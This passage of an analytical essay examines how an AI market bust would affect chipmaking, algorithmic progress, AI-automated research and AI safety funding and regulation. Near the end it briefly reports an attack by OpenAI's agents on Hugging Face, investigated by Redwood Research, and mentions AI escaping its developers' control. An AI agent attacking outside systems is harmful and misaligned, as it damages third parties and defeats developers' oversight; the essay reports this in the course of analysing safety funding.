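Micron then reduced its capital expenditure to about $7 billion, and SK Hynix said it would more than halve its own. Samsung, the last of the three to cut back, reduced production in April 2023. Prices began to recover that autumn.

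Demand from AI then grew faster than the makers could add capacity. Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* reports that Micron's revenue reached $133 billion in its 2026 financial year and attributes the rise in prices to a global memory shortage. The 2023 cuts probably worsened this shortage, so a slump in PCs and phones may have limited the supply of AI hardware three years later.

### When the next chips arrived

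The table gives approximate worldwide figures for the four slumps. A process generation is a way of making chips that fits more transistors into the same area than the one before. Names such as "90-nanometre" identify a generation but no longer give an exact size.

| Slump | Chip sales | Investment | Next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Down 17% | Capital expenditure down at least 10% | One-megabit memory in about 1986, three years after the previous generation |
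| 2001 | Down 32% | Equipment sales down 59% over two years | Intel's 90-nanometre chips in early 2004, a few months late |
| 2008–09 | Down 3%, then 9% | Equipment sales down 63% over two years | Intel's 32-nanometre chips in January 2010, about on time |
| 2022–23 | Down 8% in 2023 | Equipment sales down 1%, with much deeper cuts by memory makers | TSMC's 2-nanometre process in late 2025, as it had planned before the slump |

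The 2001 slump was unusually severe. Sales of integrated circuits in the third quarter of 2001 were 44% lower than in the fourth quarter of 2000, according to figures from the research firm IC Insights cited by Evertiq. Intel still introduced its next three generations of chip technology about two years apart.

Intel's longest delay came during a boom, with chip sales setting records in 2017 and 2018. Intel planned to introduce 10-nanometre chips in 2016 but didn't sell them in large numbers until 2019, mainly because it couldn't make enough that worked. Technical difficulty therefore seems to have delayed new generations of chips more than a lack of money did, at least at the leading companies.

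Launch dates can hide some harm, because a company can launch a chip on time but make very few. The leading companies can also change. In 1985 Intel stopped making its main type of memory chip because Japanese companies had driven prices down. Memory still improved on schedule because Japanese companies kept investing. The American share of the world chip market fell to about 34% in the mid-1980s and recovered to about 52% by 2001, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004).

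### Companies that failed and companies that kept building

Whether a chipmaker's bankruptcy destroys capacity depends largely on whether someone wants to keep using its plants to make the same product. Two memory makers failed during and after the 2008–09 slump. The German company Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009. Rivals later adopted its best technology, a memory-cell design, but its main plant in Dresden switched to other kinds of chips. Japan's Elpida filed for bankruptcy in February 2012 with debts of about $5.5 billion. Micron bought it the next year and still makes memory at its Hiroshima plant.

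TSMC, by contrast, increased its investment. Its sales in the first quarter of 2009 were less than half those of a year earlier. Its founder, Morris Chang, returned as chief executive in June and raised planned capital expenditure for the year from about $1.5 billion to $2.7 billion. Capital expenditure reached $5.9 billion in 2010, and the new capacity was ready for the boom in smartphones.

Most chipmakers are slower to increase investment after a slump. According to AnySilicon's *Semiconductor Industry Capex History and Forecast 1983-2020*, they usually waited for four to six good quarters before investing much more. After each slump up to 2010, a year of at least 45% growth in capital expenditure followed within about two years. After the next slump, in 2012–13, there was no comparable rise until 2017. If spending has halved, a 45% rise still leaves it more than a quarter below its peak.

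In 2012, early in that slump, Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought about €3.9 billion of shares in their supplier ASML and promised another €1.4 billion for its research. ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers with light. Much of the research money went to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which can print finer patterns. Chipmakers began using it in volume only around 2018 and 2019, many years later than the industry had hoped, because a strong enough light source was so hard to build. But the deal shows that rich customers will sometimes fund a supplier's research during a slump when they need the result.

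### What a slump can delay

New plants and equipment orders are the easiest parts of chip progress to postpone. Intel built the shell of a plant called Fab 42 in Arizona, then announced in 2014 that it would leave it empty because demand for PCs was weak. The plant didn't start production until 2020. Memory makers cut plants and equipment more readily than TSMC does because memory prices fall so far in slumps.

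Companies are much less likely to cut chip designs already under way. A complex chip takes several years to design, so by the time a slump begins, a company has often spent most of the money and needs the new product to win back customers. Market leaders also tend to protect their R&D spending, as Intel did in 2001 and 2009. ASML's sales fell by almost half in 2009, but it cut research by only about a tenth.

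Weaker companies are more likely to cut research. Even so, George Scalise, who led the Semiconductor Industry Association, reported in 2001 that the price of a bit of memory was still falling on schedule, to about 5% of its 1995 level. This price drop is weak evidence that the technology was on schedule, because a glut also lowers prices.

### Chipmakers' plans at the end of 2026

Chip shares had crashed by late November 2026, and SK Hynix's were about 65% below their peak. According to NDTV Profit, Nvidia's shares cost about 13 times its expected yearly earnings, the lowest multiple in five years. But chipmakers' revenues and planned investment were still rising fast.

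TSMC kept its 2026 capital expenditure at $60–64 billion and said it would invest significantly more in 2026–28 than in the previous three years (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). In October, it thought it was too early to give a figure for 2027, but analysts expected about $75 billion on average. It had nearly 25 building projects in progress (Wallstreetcn, *台积电法说会*, 2026). By 10 November, when AI shares were already falling, its board had approved another $40.9 billion for plants, equipment and research (UDN, *台積電核准1.34兆元資本預算 建廠與擴充產能*).

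SK Hynix said in late October that it would invest considerably more in 2027, but in stages, according to Edaily's *내년 투자 규모 확대…투자 단계적 집행* (2026). It described its main memory products as effectively sold out through 2029. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* reports that signed long-term contracts cover just over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, so the company is counting volumes still under negotiation as sold.

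Micron expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second, for a total above $50 billion, compared with $27 billion the year before. Nearly half will go on construction, which lets Micron decide later how much equipment to install, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*. In a bust, these buildings could sit empty, as Intel's Fab 42 did.

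ASML expects orders to exceed what it can make in 2027 and 2028, and some customers want to reserve machines for 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. Customers told ASML they were building faster because their own customers had signed long contracts.

These plans all depend on the same few buyers. 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a Chinese account of SK Hynix's results call, reports that the company expects the world's cloud companies to raise capital expenditure by more than 60% in 2027. JM Financial projected a 28% rise for the four largest American cloud companies. The two figures cover different groups, but if the 28% rate applied to all cloud companies, their spending would be a fifth below what SK Hynix expects.

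The bank BNP Paribas sees a risk of an oversupply of memory chips from mid-2027 if cloud companies cut back just as new plants open, according to the German article *Micron Aktie* (2026). Micron's next two sites are due to start production around then. Many of its contracts give it some protection by obliging customers to pay even if they don't take the chips. But the deposits and other financial commitments in its first 26 long-term deals total $32 billion, about a quarter of one year's revenue, and many of the deals run for five years.

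Chipmakers have also been poor judges of slumps during them. In autumn 2001 Scalise thought sales would start growing again within months and then grow 17% a year for 10 to 15 years. Even from the low level of 2001, that growth would have taken sales to about $570 billion by 2010, but they reached about $300 billion.

### When AI would feel the delay

The first year or two of a chipmaking slump would have little effect on AI, because labs and cloud companies would run short of money before they ran short of chips. TSMC has already done much of the work on A14, its next major process after 2-nanometre, and plans to start volume production in 2028.

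The first harm would probably come when buyers returned. If chipmakers cancelled plants in 2027 and demand recovered in 2028, replacement plants might not open until 2030 or 2031. Finished but empty buildings could be ready sooner, perhaps within a year or so. The case for a short delay requires AI companies to catch up by buying chips quickly, which they couldn't do until those plants opened. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes a similar problem on a small scale after 2020, when demand for cars returned sooner than carmakers expected and they couldn't get enough chips. Carmakers buy only about a tenth of the world's chips and mostly need older types.

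Cuts to research would take longer to have an effect. They would mainly delay the generation after A14, which might otherwise arrive around 2030, and the AI models that labs train on it a year or so later. A late generation would also do less harm than a failure to build plants. If better chips normally let a dollar buy 40% more compute each year, a one-year delay would set back a lab whose compute grows 4x a year by about three months. It would lose a full year only if its budget were frozen and better chips were its only source of growth.

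AI's share of demand is the main reason this cycle could differ from earlier ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected AI to use nearly 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in the second half of 2026, according to UDN's *台積電明年資本支出上看900億美元！估3奈米產能利用率衝破120%* (2026). If AI buyers halved their orders, TSMC would lose about 30% of its 3-nanometre business. The brokerage KGI expects the plants to run at more than 120% of normal capacity in 2027, and a 30% fall from 120% would still leave them 84% full. Contract manufacturers like TSMC were using only 30–40% of their capacity in 2001, by Scalise's figures.

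But a company whose plants are 84% full has little reason to build more. JPMorgan expects TSMC to add two to three times as much capacity in 2027 and 2028 as it has in an average year, according to UDN's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*, and much of that expansion depends on AI. Phone and PC makers would welcome cheaper chips but probably wouldn't buy enough to replace the lost AI demand. They also have almost no use for the stacked, high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so memory makers would switch to producing ordinary memory. After an AI bust, the next generation of chips could therefore arrive close to schedule, but AI companies could wait years for enough of them.

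## How far AI can progress when computing power stops growing

If AI companies had to wait years for more chips, their progress would depend on how much better they could use the ones they had. People who expect a short delay think researchers would keep finding better algorithms, while those who expect a long one think researchers need more and more compute, both to find better algorithms and to benefit from them. On the estimates below, a year without any growth in compute would delay progress by perhaps five to eight months, and a second year might add a longer delay.

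### How fast algorithms improve

If a lab can match last year's model with a third of the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. By 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text had fallen 700-fold, or about 2.5x a year.

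Labs rarely retrain old models like this, so researchers usually estimate efficiency indirectly. They record how much models improved, subtract the improvement they would expect from extra compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Any error in the compute figures therefore distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress, and labs have published little about their training compute since 2024.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that efficiency rose about 3x a year. In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, put the rate at about 6x, with a range of 1x to 50x. The same month the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated a rate of 16x to 60x for labs catching up with earlier models.

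The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 3x figure covers only initial training, not improvements in post-training. MIRI's figure describes followers, who know that their goal is achievable and can copy methods or train on a leading model's answers. A lab at the frontier has nobody to copy, so MIRI's figure probably overstates how fast it could progress without more computing power.

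Suppose compute normally grows 4x a year and efficiency 3x. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 12x in a normal year but only 3x in a year of flat compute. Progress in the flat year runs at ln 3 / ln 12, or 44%, of its normal speed, which delays it by about seven months. The table gives the same calculation for the other estimates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Speed with flat compute | Delay from one flat year |
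|---|---|---|---|
| None (1x) | Bottom of Epoch AI's range | 0% | 12 months |
| 3x | Ho and colleagues | 44% | 7 months |
| 6x | Epoch AI's central estimate | 56% | 5 months |
| 16x | MIRI's lower figure | 67% | 4 months |
| 60x | MIRI's higher figure | 75% | 3 months |

The table probably understates these delays, because it holds the rate of algorithmic progress constant even when the compute for experiments stops growing. In the proportional model, with its exponent β again set to 1, flat experimental compute adds the same absolute amount of efficiency each year, so the growth rate gradually falls. A rate of 3x a year would fall to 2.1x in the first flat year and 1.5x in the second. The first flat year would then delay progress by about eight months and the second by about ten.

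### Gains that depend on scale

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify which inventions were responsible.

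Researchers took a small modern language model, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. They also compared it with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design before 2017. At the smallest scale, the LSTM needed only about eight times as much compute as the modern model. When they added other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, the total gain in efficiency was still less than 100-fold.

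Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers trained both designs at several sizes. The advantage of the modern model, a Transformer like today's language models, grew from about 8x to 29x as they set a more demanding target. Extrapolating to the computing power used in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352, and that a better balance between model size and the amount of training text reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. These two changes made up 88% of the gain they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

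Some of what looks like algorithmic progress is really growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a "mixture of experts", a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each word. They assume it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, but its advantage over an LSTM appears to grow 63% a year because developers keep training larger models. If compute stopped growing, this apparent progress would stop too, even if researchers had as many new ideas as before.

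A frontier lab with flat compute would still have an advantage over a small lab. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that when gains depend on scale, a new algorithm may help much more with a large fixed compute budget than with a small one. The frontier lab's main problem would be finding another advance as important as the Transformer. If a method helped only in training runs too large for the lab's compute, it would look useless in the lab's experiments.

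The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. Their figure for 2023 is therefore a long extrapolation, and it is sensitive to how well they trained the LSTMs. Ho and colleagues searched data on past models for a related effect, a change in how fast performance improves with scale, and found it negligible. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They cite an estimate that switching to these models was worth a tenfold increase in initial training compute.

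Labs may also have found methods that work best at large scale because they were looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple formulas for capability, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute:

A × C

min(A, C) × C

Better algorithms always help in the first case, but in the second they help only until the quality of algorithms (A) reaches the level of computing power (C). For example, if C stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing.

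The second formula is an extreme case. Cunningham and colleagues point out that labs have had little reason to look for algorithms suited to a fixed budget while their budgets were growing. A long freeze would give them a reason, and university researchers already do some of this work. The historical record may therefore understate what labs could achieve with flat compute, though redirecting research would take time and help least at the start of a bust.

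### Where the labs' chips go

A lab could also respond to a freeze by using its chips differently. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users. The $1.8 billion probably excludes Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models in its own products.

Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went on the final training runs for models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese labs. Final runs made up about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

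A lab whose computing power stopped growing could keep training larger models for about a year. If final runs took 10% of its research compute, it could make them four times larger by cutting everything else from 90% to 60%. That would leave a third less compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The lab couldn't repeat the increase the next year, because another fourfold increase would take 160% of its research compute.

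Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5, released in 2025, than for that of GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model. A better model therefore doesn't always need a larger final run. But OpenAI's total spending on research compute was projected to rise to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 isn't an example of progress with flat compute. OpenAI's 2026 models aren't either, because the company committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for that year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

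The table shows how much research compute a lab could gain by switching every chip that serves users to research. Anthropic's figures come from its share prospectus, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which had to estimate how much compute went to research and how much to free use.

| Lab and period | Research, training and internal use | Paying and free users | Gain if all of it moved to research | Time to grow that much at 4x a year |
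|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 36% | 3 months |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $1.1 billion | 95% | 6 months |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $5.9 billion | $3.0 billion | 51% | 4 months |

No lab would turn away every customer. If Anthropic had moved half the compute it used to serve paying customers to research in the first half of 2026, its research compute would have risen by 20%, less than it normally grows in two months. The move would have freed $1.2 billion of compute but lost about $8 billion of revenue, which could have paid for far more chips.

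A lab short of money would do better to move chips from research to serving customers, as long as it had customers waiting. Anthropic had more demand than its available compute could serve, according to its prospectus.

Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A lab with enough money could therefore keep adding compute for a while by outbidding other users for chips, even if the world's total stayed flat. This would be easier if a glut made chips cheap.

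### AI that does AI research

Money would matter less to AI progress if AI systems could do enough of the research themselves. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Even if Claude did a quarter of the work very quickly, the other three-quarters, or the wait for experiments, could still slow research.

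Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong a software-only feedback loop would have to be to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They multiply three numbers:

- the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort
- the percentage gain in research effort from a 1% rise in capability
- the percentage gain in capability from a 1% rise in efficiency

If the product is greater than 1, progress speeds up by itself. If it is less than 1, progress slows down unless the lab adds researchers or compute.

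They take the first number to be about 1, because efficiency and research effort had both been growing about 3x a year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They put the third number at about 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to keep accelerating by themselves. But 9% is an average, and they think each new point raises productivity by more than the last.

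At 9% per point, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56. The next table adds loops of different strengths to the earlier calculation, in which efficiency initially grows 3x a year and research compute stays flat.

| Strength of the loop | Efficiency gain in the first flat year | In the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no help from AI | 2.1x | 1.5x |
| 0.56, the rough estimate | 2.5x | 1.9x |
| 1, the threshold | 3x | 3x |
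| 1.2 | 3.5x | 5.2x |

At its estimated strength, the loop makes little difference. After two years without growth in computing power, AI would be about 1.4 years behind its normal path, compared with 1.5 years without any help from AI. If the loop were stronger than the threshold, progress would speed up on the chips labs already had, and a bust would matter less each year.

Even a strong loop would need a lot of compute to run the AI researchers and test their ideas, and in a freeze, using more chips to run the researchers would leave fewer for experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

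Extra automated researchers may also run out of useful ideas quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The returns to spending on human researchers diminished much more slowly.

AI might also improve only part of the process. If two steps each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues also think a loop could speed up progress on tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, but not on judgment or learning in unfamiliar situations.

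A bust would directly damage another feedback loop, in which better AI attracts more money, which buys more chips. Labs would then have a stronger reason to protect their work on automating research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that automating research is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

### Evidence that could settle the question

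Chinese labs offer a partial test of progress with limited compute because export controls restrict their access to chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts them about eight months behind the American leaders. That is a small gap given the difference in compute. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on research compute in 2024 as Zhipu did in the year to June 2025. If compute grew 4x a year, it would take more than two years to rise 23-fold.

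But Chinese labs have also learned from American models. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to help train its own models. A better test would be a leading lab that kept its researchers while its research compute stopped growing.

Labs could test how much their progress depends on compute without waiting for a bust. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. An easier option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone nearly doubled progress, compute would not be the main constraint, and a short delay would be more plausible. An earlier study looked at this question using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but its results were inconclusive.

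If a bust froze research compute but efficiency kept rising 3x a year, AI progress would run at 44% of its normal speed in both the first and second years. If the efficiency gains faded as the proportional model implies, it would run at 30% in the first year and 17% in the second. Measures of AI progress may be too imprecise to tell the two cases apart in the first year, but the larger gap in the second should be easier to detect.

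## Whether a bust would help or harm AI safety

If a bust slowed AI progress, people working on AI safety would have more time. AI safety covers the research, testing and laws that aim to stop advanced AI from causing serious harm, for example by escaping its developers' control. But a bust would also reduce funding for this work, probably before it slowed AI progress. Donors' shares lose value the day the market falls, while the shortage of chips that would slow progress takes one to three years to appear.

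### What safety could gain

Extra time would help lawmakers because they work slowly. The EU's AI Act took about 3.3 years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to coming into force in August 2024. A lab's compute would grow roughly 90-fold in that time if it grew 4x a year. The 1.4-year delay from a two-year bust in the earlier example would cover less than half of that period, so it would mainly help laws already well advanced.

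Governments and charities might also find it easier to hire AI researchers. Alexander Berger, who runs the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, noted that the American and British AI safety institutes had struggled to keep staff, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The institutes can't match the labs' pay, much of which comes in shares, but a crash would narrow the gap. The economists Markus Nagler, Marc Piopiunik and Martin West found a similar pattern among 33,000 teachers in Florida, where those who started work during recessions raised test scores more than others did. But safety groups could hire good researchers in a bust only if they still had money for salaries.

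AI companies might also lose political influence, though lobbying costs them so little that they could easily keep paying for it. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI spent more than twice that much on an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

### The debate about preparing for a crash

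In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, Remmelt (2024) asked people worried about AI how a crash would change their plans. In this scenario, investment collapses, the public turns against AI, and politicians stop listening to the industry's lobbyists. One respondent would use the lull to pass rules that safety advocates already wanted, such as controls on large models and international treaties. Remmelt suggested that developers should need approval before releasing a model and that independent auditors should check their safety tests.

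Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, argued that a crash would be the best chance to restrict AI companies but that the AI safety community would waste it. Many of its members had taken jobs advising companies and governments. Remmelt thought this approach was already failing and that warnings about powerful AI would sound absurd while AI companies were collapsing. Remmelt also argued that lasting reform would need a broad coalition and perhaps civil disobedience, and that the community had little experience of either. Remmelt therefore wanted to fund a separate movement led by experienced organisers.

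The alternative was to wait for a "warning shot", an incident frightening enough to make people act. Remmelt thought this was riskier, because AI that could cause such an incident would already be powerful, and the industry might still persuade investors and politicians to support it.

One reader of *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* complained that the post didn't explain how to take advantage of a crash. Another doubted that a crash would change many minds, predicting that richer companies would buy the failed ones, people would keep using AI, and only the investors would be outraged. This commenter wanted safety advocates to keep working with AI companies, because researchers from bankrupt labs would still have influence in their next jobs. Remmelt replied that many other groups were already angry about AI, including artists, privacy campaigners and families targeted by deepfakes,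 and that a crash could intensify their anger.

Preparing for a crash is hard without knowing when it will come. Remmelt's estimate of the chance of a crash by August 2029 fell from 90% in October 2024 to 40% in February 2025, largely because technology leaders had quickly gained influence over the US government. By March it had risen to 70%. Remmelt also bet that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* includes a comment from early 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed the bet's revenue thresholds. The other party asked Remmelt for payment months before the sell-off began.

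Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 after promising tougher AI regulation, according to NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). The worst of the crash came after the election, and CNA lists the expected regulation among the causes of the sell-off. The politics of late 2026 are therefore weak evidence that a crash makes regulation more likely, since the prospect of regulation helped cause the crash.

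A crash may also lead to laws about finance instead of safety. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which dealt with company accounts and audits, within days of WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* describes proposals by Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt Law School meant to prevent an economic crisis. Such laws might protect investors and banks without requiring anyone to test an AI model.

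### A slowdown without a plan

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step and that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match it.

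A bust would slow the companies that were short of money, which might not be the ones with the most dangerous models. It would end when investors returned, even if researchers had made no progress on safety. A planned slowdown could instead stop training when tests found a dangerous ability, while letting harmless work continue.

The recovery from a bust could also be dangerous. Suppose again that compute grows 1.5x a year for two years and then 6x a year for another two, instead of the usual 4x. During the recovery, AI would progress at

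ln 6 / ln 4 ≈ 1.3

times its normal speed. Advanced AI would still arrive about 0.8 years late, but researchers would have less time to study each new model in the years just before it. Those models would probably be the most important ones to study.

One advantage of a bust over a planned slowdown is that it doesn't require rivals to trust one another. A lab might secretly break an agreement to train smaller models, but it can't train a larger one if it can't pay for it.

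### Safety teams under financial pressure

Several technology companies cut their ethics and responsible-AI teams in the 2022–23 downturn. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, though it said most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company. Twitter laid off all but one member of its ethical-AI team that November, after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft's ethics and society team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023, as part of job cuts that affected less than 5% of its staff, but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.

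Lack of money doesn't fully explain these cuts. According to the newsletter Platformer, a Microsoft executive told the ethics team in 2022 that the company's leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. That pressure came from a commercial opportunity. Safety teams are vulnerable in good times too. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people, during the boom of 2024.

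Evidence from other industries suggests that companies become less careful when they are short of money. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable American airlines, particularly small ones, had more accidents and other safety incidents. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in 2016 that workplace injuries increased when companies had more debt or lost cash flow. Crashes and injuries are often expensive for the company responsible. An AI lab may never lose money from skipping a safety test, so it has even less reason to protect its testing budget.

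Some labs would feel this pressure more than others. When Anthropic delayed its next frontier model in November, it was close to breaking even and had just raised $81 billion, which made waiting much easier. A lab running out of money would have a strong reason to release a new model as soon as customers would pay for it.

A bust might also leave the most capable AI in fewer hands. In previous technology crashes, newcomers bought failed companies' equipment cheaply. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubts that newcomers could do the same with three-year-old AI chips, because the largest companies could still afford the newest ones. With fewer labs, agreement on safety rules might be easier, and a government would have fewer companies to inspect. But if a cloud company bought a struggling lab, it could drop the lab's safety commitments,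 and researchers who objected would have fewer other places to work.

### Donors whose wealth is in AI shares

Many independent AI safety groups rely on a few rich donors. The table shows the five largest funders by expected giving in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The bulletin's figures are often based on best guesses.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Connection to AI shares |
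|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mostly a Facebook fortune; its main donors were early investors in Anthropic |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Depends on the donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Also makes for-profit investments |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Its funder, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic |

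The bulletin's figures for all funders add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. The $1 billion figure for Coefficient is probably too high, because Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in total, half of it to global health charities, and the other half also has to cover animal welfare.

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, about 14% of the 2026 total, is the clearest case of safety money that depends on the value of an AI lab. Coefficient's dependence on AI valuations is harder to measure. Its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, reportedly moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025, and their Meta shares could also fall in an AI bust.

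Expected funding depends much more heavily on the value of AI shares than current funding does. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for charity. If they gave away 10% a year, they would give $37 billion, or $18.5 billion if a bust halved those assets. Even if only 5% of the smaller sum went to AI safety, the field would get $925 million a year, more than it received in 2025. A bust might therefore cancel much of an expected increase without reducing safety funding below its recent level.

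But donors may not give that much. Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Their pledge was worth about $100 billion at the share price's low on 25 November and $162 billion eight days later. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the founders could withdraw it. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so a fall in the price before then could reduce their donations even if the shares later recovered.

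Some charitable budgets already reflect this expected wealth. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the one-off increase from $175 million to $1 billion mostly to growing expectations of future funding. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* notes Coefficient's warning that much of this funding depended on "some extremely volatile assets".

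The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 shows how quickly such money can disappear. By that September, FTX's charitable Future Fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes. Its staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, paused most new commitments in AI safety and related fields while it reconsidered its plans. Funding later recovered, helped by the interest in AI that followed ChatGPT's release 19 days after the bankruptcy, but safety groups couldn't expect a similar rise in interest after an AI bust.

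Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But AI safety groups as a whole rely heavily on Coefficient, which supplied about 70% of the money in the bulletin's 2025 figures. A $36 million Coefficient grant went to Redwood Research, which helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would reduce the budget for such investigations just as the need for them grew.

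Losing this money could make safety groups more independent. The forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* asks what happens when an AI company's employees become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. A bust would reduce that conflict of interest, but organisations that lost their funding would need to replace it to continue their oversight.

### Whether people would still listen to warnings

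*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that after a bust, people will dismiss talk of AGI and its dangers as sales talk. It argues that OpenAI in particular has used the supposed danger of its technology to attract investors. Journalists and funders would turn to other topics, and talented young people might avoid the field. The post quotes Ed Zitron, who called *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, "propaganda built to scare you".

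The post recommends that safety researchers emphasise harm from current systems, such as chatbots that manipulate people, and work more closely with AI ethics researchers. It also recommends that they criticise companies that exaggerated their progress and, if language models have not led to AGI, work out why. This could protect safety researchers' credibility, but it might be difficult for those who work at these companies or receive money from their shareholders.

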